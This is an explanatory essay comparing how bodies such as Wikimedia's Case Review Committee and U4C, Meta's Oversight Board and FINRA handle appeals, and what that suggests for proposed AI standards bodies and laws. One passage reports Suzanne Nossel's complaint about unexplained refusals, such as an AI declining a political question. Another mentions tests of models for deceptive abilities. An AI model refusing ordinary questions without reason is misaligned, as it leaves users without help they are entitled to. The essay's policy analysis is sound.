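The Wikimedia Foundation's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, appoints ten to twelve experienced volunteers to the committee. Stewards, volunteers with powers across all Wikimedia sites, help assess the applicants. Current and former Foundation staff can't serve. Members sign confidentiality agreements and spend up to five hours a week reading case files. In its call for applicants, the Foundation said that the files were long and written in complex English, and that it couldn't provide translations. In September 2020, English Wikipedia's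 arbitrators considered a motion to bar sitting arbitrators from joining the Foundation's committee (*Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 13*, 2020).

The members are anonymous to protect them from retaliation and outside pressure, including from hostile governments. Some Foundation staff and trustees know who they are, as does the Ombuds Commission, a small group of trusted volunteers. The Foundation tries to keep the names from Trust and Safety. An accused editor doesn't know who the reviewers are, so he can't ask one to step aside and has to rely on them to declare their own conflicts of interest.

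Only the people directly involved in a case can appeal, and the committee reviews each case only once. A complainant can appeal if the Foundation investigated and took no action, so the committee can correct decisions that were too lenient as well as those that were too harsh. But it can't review a decision by Trust and Safety to decline to investigate a complaint and refer it to the community.

The committee also can't review cases that the Foundation handles because of legal, regulatory or employment obligations. A Foundation lawyer decides which cases these are before the committee sees any files. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reported that only some of the banned users could appeal to the committee. The organisation whose decision is under appeal can therefore exclude the case from review, although a lawyer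 could reasonably want to keep a criminal matter away from volunteers.

At least five members review each appeal. Within 14 business days, they decide by simple majority whether the Foundation was right to take the case instead of leaving it to the local community, whether staff collected enough evidence, whether that evidence shows a violation, and whether the sanction fits. They don't have to defer to Trust and Safety on any of these questions. However, they work only from the file, so they may never learn about a witness the staff overlooked.

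The committee can uphold a decision, overturn it or send it back for further investigation, but it can't impose sanctions. Any existing sanction stays in force during further investigation. The charter commits the Foundation to reversing an overturned sanction as soon as it can, but the committee's decisions first go to the General Counsel for "formal approval". The General Counsel also receives Trust and Safety's proposals for sanctions and can replace members of the committee at her discretion. This may be harmless in practice, but the volunteers' independence depends on the restraint of someone who has a role in the original decisions.

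The public learns how many decisions the committee has upheld, overturned or sent back, but can identify the cases only when the committee overturns a sanction. If the tally showed that the committee had upheld 18 of 20 decisions, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Foundation was usually right or the reviewers were too trusting. English Wikipedia's arbitrators also hear some appeals in private, and in April 2021 they began publishing periodic reports on them, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2021).

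If the committee had existed in June 2019, Fram could probably have appealed to it, since his case concerned harassment. Five volunteers would have read the confidential file and might have lifted the ban within a month. But the charter would not have entitled him to see the evidence or respond to it. If the volunteers had upheld the ban, other editors would have seen only that the committee's case count had risen by one.

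### The Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee

The Foundation created the Case Review Committee as an interim body and expected a permanent process to replace it by 1 July 2021. That process was to come with enforcement of the Universal Code of Conduct, a set of minimum standards of behaviour adopted in 2021 for all Wikimedia projects. A copy of the committee's charter marked for revision after changes made in 2024 still describes the committee as interim.

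The code now has an elected body, the Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee (U4C), which mainly hears complaints and appeals when a local community can't or won't enforce the code, or repeatedly makes decisions that conflict with it. For example, the administrators of a small Wikipedia might all be friends of the person accused of harassment. The duties listed in Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee* all concern the code and how communities enforce it, and don't mention appeals against the Foundation's own bans.

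The U4C could still make such bans less necessary. In 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation justified stepping in by citing rare cases in which communities "consistently struggle" to uphold the rules. People can now take such complaints to a committee chosen by editors. According to *U4C Election* (2026), a Wikimedia blog post, the committee filled a gap because editors had previously raised serious complaints in open discussions, which were not designed for investigations or private evidence. But the U4C would rarely hear a single quarrel from English Wikipedia, since it ranks equally with the Arbitration Committee and is a last resort for systemic failures.

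Editors approved the U4C's charter in early 2024 by 1,249 votes to 420, according to Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee/Charter/Vote results* (2024). In the first election, later that year, 37 candidates ran and 1,300 people voted, according to Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee/Election/2024/Results* (2024). Voters could support or oppose each candidate in a secret ballot.

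The committee has sixteen voting seats, half of them reserved for particular regions, but only eight were filled on 30 November 2025. The Signpost (2025) had reported in August that the U4C was inviting people to join as non-voting members, and two were serving by November. *U4C Election* attributes the vacancies to the difficulty of the work, which includes reading long reports in many languages, and to voters' selectiveness about whom they trust with it. Candidates with experience of hard cases have probably also annoyed some voters, whose opposing votes count against them.

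The U4C scheduled its next election for 25 April to 1 June 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Administrators' newsletter/2026/5* (2026). In November 2025, its seats for Latin America and the Caribbean, Central and Eastern Europe, and sub-Saharan Africa were all empty.

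## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside panel called the Oversight Board overrule its decisions on individual posts. The board began taking cases in 2020. Its members are paid, unlike the volunteers on the Wikimedia Foundation's Case Review Committee, and it publishes their names and the reasons for its rulings.

Meta created the Board after a run of scandals. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, says it came "out of utter crisis", not idealism (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, 2026). He mentions the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data and the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar, which critics blamed partly on Facebook.

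### The trust and the members

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta pays the Board through a trust. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and signs contracts with its members. Meta agreed to fund the trust for at least six years in advance and can't take back money it has given. It decides on later funding after reading the trust's annual reports, so a ruling it dislikes might affect the next grant.

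Perez (2026) reported in *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* that the Board had recently received enough money to continue through 2028. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, one of the Board's founding members writes that Meta is still the trust's only contributor. The founding member denies that this has compromised the Board's independence but recommends more varied funding for any equivalent body for AI.

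Meta also selects the trustees. They don't review cases, but they appoint the Board's members and help approve its budget. Meta picked the first co-chairs and chose the other initial members with them. The Board now finds its own candidates, votes on each one and sends the names to the trustees, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years.

The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. However, the code's grounds for disqualification include anything that creates "a reputational risk to the board", which a hostile trustee could try to stretch to cover a member whose rulings had caused an outcry. The protection therefore depends partly on whom Meta chooses as trustees.

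### From an appeal to a ruling

Suppose Facebook removes a breast cancer campaign photograph because it shows a nipple. If the woman who posted it appeals to Meta and loses, she has 15 days to take the case to the Board, as long as her account is still active. If Meta had left it up, someone who reported it could have appealed instead. The Board can't hear disputes about private messages or intellectual property, or cases where its ruling might expose Meta to criminal liability or government action. Meta decides which cases are legally ineligible and must give the Board its reasons.

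The woman's chances of a hearing are tiny. Michael McConnell, one of the first co-chairs, predicted in Fortune's *Facebook appoints oversight board members* (2020) that the volume of disputes would force the Board to select "just a few". Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside the company, told Yoshino that it might take one in 100,000 cases, "if that". Even if this loose estimate were ten times too low, the Board would hear only one appeal in 10,000.

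Klonick thinks criticising the Board for this is misguided, because many of the disputes involve plain errors that Meta is willing to correct. Her point is reasonable if the Board's purpose is to guide Meta's later decisions, but it doesn't help users affected by plain errors that nobody corrected.

A committee of Board members chooses the cases by majority vote, favouring those that are important or likely to set a precedent, and the full Board can override its choices. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects, hears each standard case. Meta must give the panel the post, its history and the company's reasons for its decision. The panel can ask outside experts what a slogan or gesture means locally.

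The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) requires the panel to determine whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's policies and values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. It doesn't require the panel to defer to Meta. Earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" in similar cases, so they carry more weight than past decisions do at Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee.

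The panel tries to reach consensus and decides by majority if it can't. No member may abstain. The panel must explain its decision in plain language and may include the minority's reasons. The Board doesn't reveal who sat on the panel, so readers can't tell who dissented. Before publication, the draft goes to all Board members, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel.

The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, the Board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing the selection, and Meta then has seven days to comply. If each takes the full time, Meta restores the cancer campaign's photograph after about six months.

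The Board can rule on urgent cases within 30 days and has designed a procedure that could produce a decision in as little as 48 hours. Only Meta can refer a case for this faster review, although the co-chairs can use it for a case they have already selected if Meta consents. At first, the Board had to accept Meta's urgent referrals, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020), but the co-chairs can now refuse them. Meta decides what happens to the post while the Board deliberates.

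### Rulings and recommendations

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless complying would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can only recommend broader changes, such as rewriting Meta's nudity rule or retraining the software that enforces it. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can reject the recommendation.

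*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines full and partial adoption and gives every recommendation the same weight. Meta would also score 75% if it accepted three recommendations that were easy to implement and rejected a fourth that would have changed how it makes money.

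Yoshino recalls that when he interviewed for the Board, he kept asking whether its rulings were binding, because he didn't want to be an ornament. He now thinks the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings. Many of its cases involve obvious mistakes that Meta would have corrected if anyone there had looked properly. One post used a picture of a curtain and a caption about curtains hanging themselves to encourage trans people to kill themselves. The ruling could remove only that post, but the Board also asked whether Meta was training its moderators to recognise such coded attacks, which could affect thousands of other posts.

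The Board's co-chairs give further examples in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They credit the Board's work with getting Meta to tell users which rule they broke when it removes a post. They also urged Meta to find alternatives to "strikes", the penalty points that can lead to account restrictions. Since early 2025, a user who commits a first minor violation has been able to complete an educational exercise instead of receiving a strike.

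The co-chairs have an interest in saying that the Board works, and Meta might have made some of these changes anyway. Klonick, a less partial source, says that senior people at Meta who had tried to stop the project later changed their minds, partly because the Board does difficult thinking that the company's policy staff would otherwise have to do. This evidence is anecdotal, and a company might also like a review body because it is convenient.

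Binding rulings matter most when Meta would rather not comply. The Board once ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Meta removed the video, although it had an arguable case for leaving it up and Yoshino feared that Hun Sen would respond by expelling Facebook from the country.

### A ban reaches the Board

The Board reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, but it did not take its first case about a permanent ban until January 2026. It then accepted a referral about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta had permanently disabled in 2025. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that the company found the case difficult because its values of safety, voice and dignity conflicted.

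The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) upheld Meta's ban of an account after finding that two of its posts, which showed a journalist with a bullseye over her face, were credible threats. But the Board criticised Meta's rules and procedures. Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, which left her in danger for longer. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

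Those penalties were also badly designed. Short of a permanent ban, Meta could only limit an Instagram account's features, such as live broadcasting. It had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but many users never broadcast live and would hardly notice the restriction. Meta also explained its rules inconsistently. It said on one page that a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that the threshold was ten. The Board called for clear rules, detailed reasons for bans, a fair appeals process and intermediate penalties such as a temporary suspension.

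More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms, and many of them had lost their own accounts. Some said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child abuse material. The Board couldn't take their cases because it has no authority to hear appeals against bans. The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* confirms that this remained true after the ruling. Meta had started the case itself, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. A company that chooses which of its bans to send for review will probably choose ones it expects to defend successfully, so the Board's decision to uphold this one is little evidence about the others.

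The Board ruled four and a half months after announcing the case, though it aims to rule within three months. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered general principles to the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer.

### What Meta kept from the Board

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gave some high-profile users' posts an additional review. According to Aswad and colleagues, a post that Meta had already identified as breaking the rules could stay up for days during this review, when such posts spread fastest.

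In 2021, Meta gave the Board incomplete information about its cross-check programme. It didn't mention the programme when it asked the Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump, and it later understated how many decisions the programme affected. In October of that year, the Board complained publicly that Meta had not been fully forthcoming. It then reviewed cross-check and made more than 32 recommendations, including that Meta be more open about the programme and hide posts that break the rules during the programme's additional review.

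The bylaws still allow Meta to refuse the Board's request for information if Meta decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need it, or if Meta has legal, privacy or safety concerns. Meta answered all the Board's questions in the 2026 account case. But reviewers can only ask about things they have reason to suspect. A panel reviewing an AI developer's risk report could receive honest answers to every question and still miss an alarming test because nobody had told it the test existed.

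Meta bypassed the Board more openly in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board. The charter allows Meta to ask for advice on its policies but doesn't require it to. In rulings that April, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and called on it to assess their effects on human rights. The founding member who wrote for Just Security also denounced Meta's retreat from moderation, warning that it would ultimately lead to more censorship.

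Neither response could reverse the changes, which also affected the Board's future rulings because it judges Meta's decisions partly by Meta's own rules. Suppose the Board orders Meta to remove an insult, and Meta then repeals the rule against such insults. Meta has obeyed the ruling, but it may well allow the next person to post the same words. The Board can object that the repeal violates human rights norms, but Meta doesn't have to restore the rule.

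### What the members propose for AI

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. They think the members should come from around the world, serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause, and that the company should not be able to take back the bodies' funding. The bodies should judge the company by standards it can't change at will, such as its own firm commitments or international human rights law. Some rulings should be binding, and the company should have to respond publicly to the rest. Yoshino and Lemos don't think Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is enough, partly because the agreement that governs it is secret.

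Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Board, is more concerned with users. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* is her response to the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. She objects that the document gives users no rights and no way to appeal. If Claude refuses to answer a political question, for example, she thinks it should explain why and say whether a less restrictive answer was available. She also thinks users should be able to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals.

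The Board's experience is probably most useful for disputes like these. A refusal resembles a removed post, since it affects an identifiable person and the company can usually reverse it. Human rights law also provides a workable test, which the Board applied to the Instagram ban. Under this test, the rule must be clear and serve a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate.

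Model releases are different because a ruling that takes six months may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Nossel warns that it will be "virtually impossible" to add missing constraints once Claude is "in the wild". The founding member's essay concludes that responding only after harm occurs is too slow for AI, and that an oversight body should be able to issue guidance on emerging risks in advance. This would differ considerably from the Board's usual work, which begins after Meta has made a decision.

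Human rights law also gives little guidance on when a model is dangerous. The rights to life and security give the developer a reason to be careful, but no treaty specifies how well a model must do on research tasks before it counts as able to automate AI research. The panel would have to use the developer's own threshold, much as the Board uses Meta's content rules, and the developer could rewrite that threshold. If the panel judged each finding by the threshold in force when the developer made the finding, the developer couldn't change the standard in the middle of a dispute, but it could still set a lenient threshold from the start.

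The reviewers would also need different skills. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast with Klonick, pointed out that it is fairly easy to recognise a post urging people to kill themselves, but very hard to find reviewers with the knowledge, time and resources to judge major decisions about AI. The founding member's essay recommends including engineers and public health specialists on such bodies alongside the lawyers.

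Yoshino would prefer several companies to fund AI oversight from the start, with more than one body so that none becomes too powerful. When he asked other technology companies to join Meta's Board, they declined. He thinks they saw it as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality and didn't want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read its published rulings for free, which gave them less reason to help fund it. He doubts that AI companies will create anything similar until a large enough crisis forces them to.

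Even a willing company would have to decide which rulings to treat as binding. Meta accepted binding rulings on individual posts, which usually had little effect on its business, but kept control of its rules. An AI developer could similarly let a panel overturn individual bans but treat its views on releasing a model as advice. Yoshino and Lemos ask for a clear distinction between binding decisions and recommendations, but don't specify which a ruling on a release would be. If it were a recommendation and the developer had 60 days to respond, as Meta does, the developer could release the model immediately and explain two months later why it had disagreed.

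## FINRA's disciplinary appeals and the plans for an AI version

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and around 600,000 people who work for them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry. Its members pay for it, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so they must obey its rulings, whereas Meta can choose which of its Oversight Board's recommendations to follow. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on plans for an AI body based on FINRA, but without a public regulator overseeing it.

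### From a complaint to a federal court

John Saad worked in Atlanta for a brokerage owned by an insurance company. In 2006, after a business trip to Memphis was canceled, he checked into an Atlanta hotel and used forged receipts to claim expenses for the trip. His employer found out and fired him. The sum was small, but the case went through every stage of FINRA's appeals system, some more than once.

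FINRA's enforcement department charged Saad in 2007 with taking his employer's money. A separate FINRA office has to authorise a complaint before the department can file it. Most people settle at or before this point, and FINRA then publishes findings that they neither admit nor deny. It also publishes contested complaints, with a warning that the allegations are unproven.

A three-member hearing panel decides contested cases. Its chair is a hearing officer, a lawyer who works for FINRA but not for its enforcement department, and the other two members normally come from the industry. The panel has no earlier ruling to defer to, so it hears the witnesses and decides by majority whether the enforcement department has shown that the violation more likely than not took place. FINRA publishes the panel's written decision. Saad's panel barred him from working for any FINRA member firm.

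Under FINRA's Code of Procedure, either side then has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry. An appeal suspends any sanction except a permanent order to stop breaking a rule, but since 2021 a hearing officer has been able to restrict what the accused does in the meantime. The council decides the case afresh but gives weight to the panel's view of which witnesses were telling the truth. It can reduce or increase a sanction. In October 2009, it upheld Saad's bar.

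The next appeal goes to the SEC and must be filed within 30 days. Fines and suspensions remain on hold during the appeal, but a bar or an expulsion takes effect unless the SEC agrees to delay it. The SEC reads the record and judges for itself whether the evidence proves a violation. It can cancel or reduce a sanction that it finds excessive or oppressive, but can't increase one. The SEC publishes its opinion. In 2010, it upheld the bar.

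Finally, Saad appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A sanction stays in force during such an appeal unless the court or the SEC suspends it. The court accepts the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and rejects a sanction only if the SEC abused its discretion. Even under this deferential standard, Saad won a partial victory in 2013, when the judges held that the SEC had ignored two of his arguments for leniency: that his employer had fired him before FINRA got involved, and that he had been under severe stress.

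The case went back to FINRA's council, which explained in 2015 why neither argument changed its decision, and the SEC agreed. In 2017, the court accepted that explanation but asked the SEC to consider whether a new Supreme Court decision affected the bar. The court ruled against Saad in November 2020, fourteen years after he had claimed expenses for the trip.

The judges could see that the SEC had left something out because its reasons were published. They could do this by comparing Saad's arguments with the SEC's answers, without knowing whether a bar was the right punishment for forging receipts. A court could check an AI developer's safety finding in much the same way, without running any tests, as long as someone had written down why the finding was correct. But Saad's case went through a long series of reviews and ended with the same bar the panel had originally imposed, and an AI model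 released in 2006 would have been obsolete before the first appeal was over.

The system also mainly protects the accused. A customer who complains about a broker can seek compensation separately but isn't a party to the disciplinary case. If the enforcement department decides not to bring a case, the customer can't appeal. In an AI version of this system, an outside researcher who thought a developer had wrongly cleared a model wouldn't be able to appeal either.

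### Expulsion before review

In 2022, a FINRA hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, over fees it had charged customers. The panel also ordered the firm to stop the practices involved. Alpine's appeal suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop the practices. The following year, FINRA's enforcement department alleged that Alpine had violated that order thousands of times and started an expedited case, in which an expulsion would take effect immediately. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution doesn't let a private body exercise such power.

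In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion on its merits or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. Since a brokerage can hardly operate outside FINRA, expulsion might destroy Alpine before the SEC had read its appeal, which would in effect leave the final decision to a private body. The SEC could have suspended the expulsion on request, but the judges didn't consider that a substitute for a full review.

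The ruling is narrower than Alpine wanted. Because it was preliminary, the court found only that Alpine would probably win on this point, and it let FINRA continue the hearing. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the hearing too, because he thought enforcing federal law in this way was the executive branch's job. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, which left the ruling in place. The case left open whether the government must appoint FINRA's hearing officers and whether FINRA can still bar individuals before the SEC reviews their cases.

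### A confidential alternative

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other power companies inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank about their mistakes. But the power companies' chief executives learn one another's results, and few want to have the worst plant. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor score costs a company money.

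Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, titled his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would threaten them all. This shared risk gives every company a reason to care about the others' safety. But shame and insurance premiums weren't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's private pressure worked better once the owner had seen what the public regulator could do. Outsiders also can't contest an INPO rating, because they don't know what it is.

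### The plans for an AI version

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI on 14 July 2026. He stopped running Google's AI work the following month and is now DeepMind's chair, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026). Under his plan, developers would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

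The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*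 cited people familiar with the plan who said the companies had decided by late September to go ahead without government oversight.

They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remained undefined, which is a large gap because FINRA could only publish advice if it couldn't enforce its rules.

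The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and several colleagues introduced in Congress in July, takes a different approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties under the bill would grow with its size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they followed it. The very largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. That requirement would apply only to companies whose revenue exceeds $5 billion and who have also spent $10 billion or more on developing AI in the past three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

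Unlike the auditor, a verifier would have to judge whether following the framework would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, including when staff use the model internally. This is much closer to reviewing whether a safety finding is true.

OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, doesn't think outside audits are enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

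None of this was law by early December 2026. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on a summary by Axios, says there was still no new legislation or serious enforcement, although developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could make everyone comply, because one company can undo a voluntary arrangement by breaking it. He proposed letting an authority stop the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate, even if no imminent danger had been identified.

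The administration's own view may become clearer when its AI task force reports. The group has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to the Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Its head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how FINRA works.

### Who would hear an appeal

If a standards body tests a new model and concludes that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer may reply that the testers had switched off the filters that would protect the public version. Someone then has to decide whether the test was fair and whether the model can be released while the dispute continues.

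Hassabis's proposal, as the Council on Foreign Relations summarises it, doesn't specify who would hear a developer's appeal. The council's experts list five unresolved questions about a body of this kind, which concern its independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and methods of measurement, but none is about appeals. They mention that the body could report to the SEC, in which case a developer could presumably appeal there, as a broker does. But the SEC's expertise is in securities, so it would have to either hire people who could judge a dispute over biological testing or defer heavily to the body it was supposed to supervise.

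As long as participation is voluntary, a developer that loses can still release its model. If the law required the body's approval before release, a refusal would resemble FINRA's expulsion of Alpine, because a private organisation would be using legal power to keep a company out of a market. A developer would probably cite that case to demand a government review before the refusal took effect. The comparison is imperfect, because delaying a model is unlikely to destroy a company like Google. But if a court accepted it, the remedy that kept Alpine in business would let the developer sell a possibly dangerous model during the appeal. Congress could avoid this by having a public agency order the hold on the model's release itself and then review the case within days.

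The Standards Authority planned by the three companies would be in an easier legal position than FINRA but have a weaker system of appeal. If the government gives it no power, *Alpine* would barely restrict it, but no equivalent of the SEC would review its decisions. The companies could create their own appeals panel, like FINRA's council, and a developer might sue for breach of contract. Neither would guarantee that a public official reviewed the safety finding.

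The FRONTIER Act provides more for the government's own decisions. According to Amuse on X, the bill lets officials impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, with administrative review afterwards. Court review of provisional orders would be limited, though developers could still bring constitutional claims. This fits the problem fairly well because the restriction takes effect before it is argued over.

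It is less clear where a developer would take an ordinary dispute with a verifier. The newsletter describes no appeal against a verifier's opinion, and neither do Ripon Advance or Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the verification model. The bill would license competing verifiers, so a developer might go to a second one instead. That would work as an appeal if the first verifier had made a mistake, but a developer could also keep looking until it found a lenient one. Fathom argues that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate in the field. For catastrophic risks, though, the bill is meant to prevent a verifier's leniency from being discovered that way.

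Gottheimer's approach would give developers a more familiar way to contest decisions, since American companies can normally challenge an agency's final decision in court. Amodei's approach would also need a way to contest decisions. Portfolio reports that he wants independent audits and an authority with blocking powers, but doesn't describe how a developer would challenge a block.

All these routes, where they exist, are for developers that think a decision was too strict. Someone who believes a verifier wrongly approved a dangerous framework would have to persuade an official to look into it, or wait for one of the developer's employees to speak up.

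### Capture, antitrust and a very small membership

The case for an industry body rests largely on money and staff. Hassabis wrote that funding should come mostly from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and people whom AI companies would otherwise hire. An industry body can also change its tests without waiting for Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* that coordination could give developers enough time to work safely. A company that delays a model for more testing loses less if its rivals have to do the same.

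The obvious worry is capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to regulate it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers paying for their own evaluation to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address this by giving its board more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors can also develop conflicts of interest. The council's experts would go further by letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what counts as safe. This priority seems right to me only if defining safety matters more than testing for it, and the two are difficult to separate in a dispute like the one over the biological test.

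Smaller companies fear a different kind of capture. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar charge against Anthropic. He claimed a model bill circulated by its lobbyists would apply to AI systems trained with a hundredth of the computing power of today's best, and that small firms couldn't afford the audits. Amodei says the rules he supports would fall only or disproportionately on the leading developers. The disagreement is partly about which developers the rules should cover, which is much easier to negotiate than whether the companies are acting in good faith.

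Verifiers could become a bottleneck even if everyone is honest. If only three organisations qualify and each has a nine-month waiting list, a new developer might run out of money while waiting, even though no one has found fault with its model. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check the market for verifiers every year.

Antitrust law creates a more immediate difficulty, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint commitment to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A lawsuit filed in September already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making such an agreement and possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal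 regulators for a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, opposes special treatment, arguing that existing laws already deal with dangerous or unvetted products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both her and her successor, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, thinks companies don't need an exemption for genuine safety work because the law doesn't forbid such work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

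Khan and Kanter's position on sharing information is well supported. Federal agencies said in 2014 that competitors could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats, and a shared method for testing models looks similar. But Mondaq notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily cover coordination over the pace of development or the timing of releases. A body that told one member to hold back a model, on the advice of the other members, would be coordinating the timing of releases. Khan's argument also leaves a gap, since laws on defective products mostly take effect after someone has been hurt.

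The securities industry shows how public supervision can protect a self-regulator from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had lost after making its members cut their direct phone lines to a Dallas broker without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. Later rulings made fair procedure less decisive, but a private AI authority would still be safer with an appeals process. By giving up on federal oversight, the three companies may have lost their best defence against antitrust suits over their coordination.

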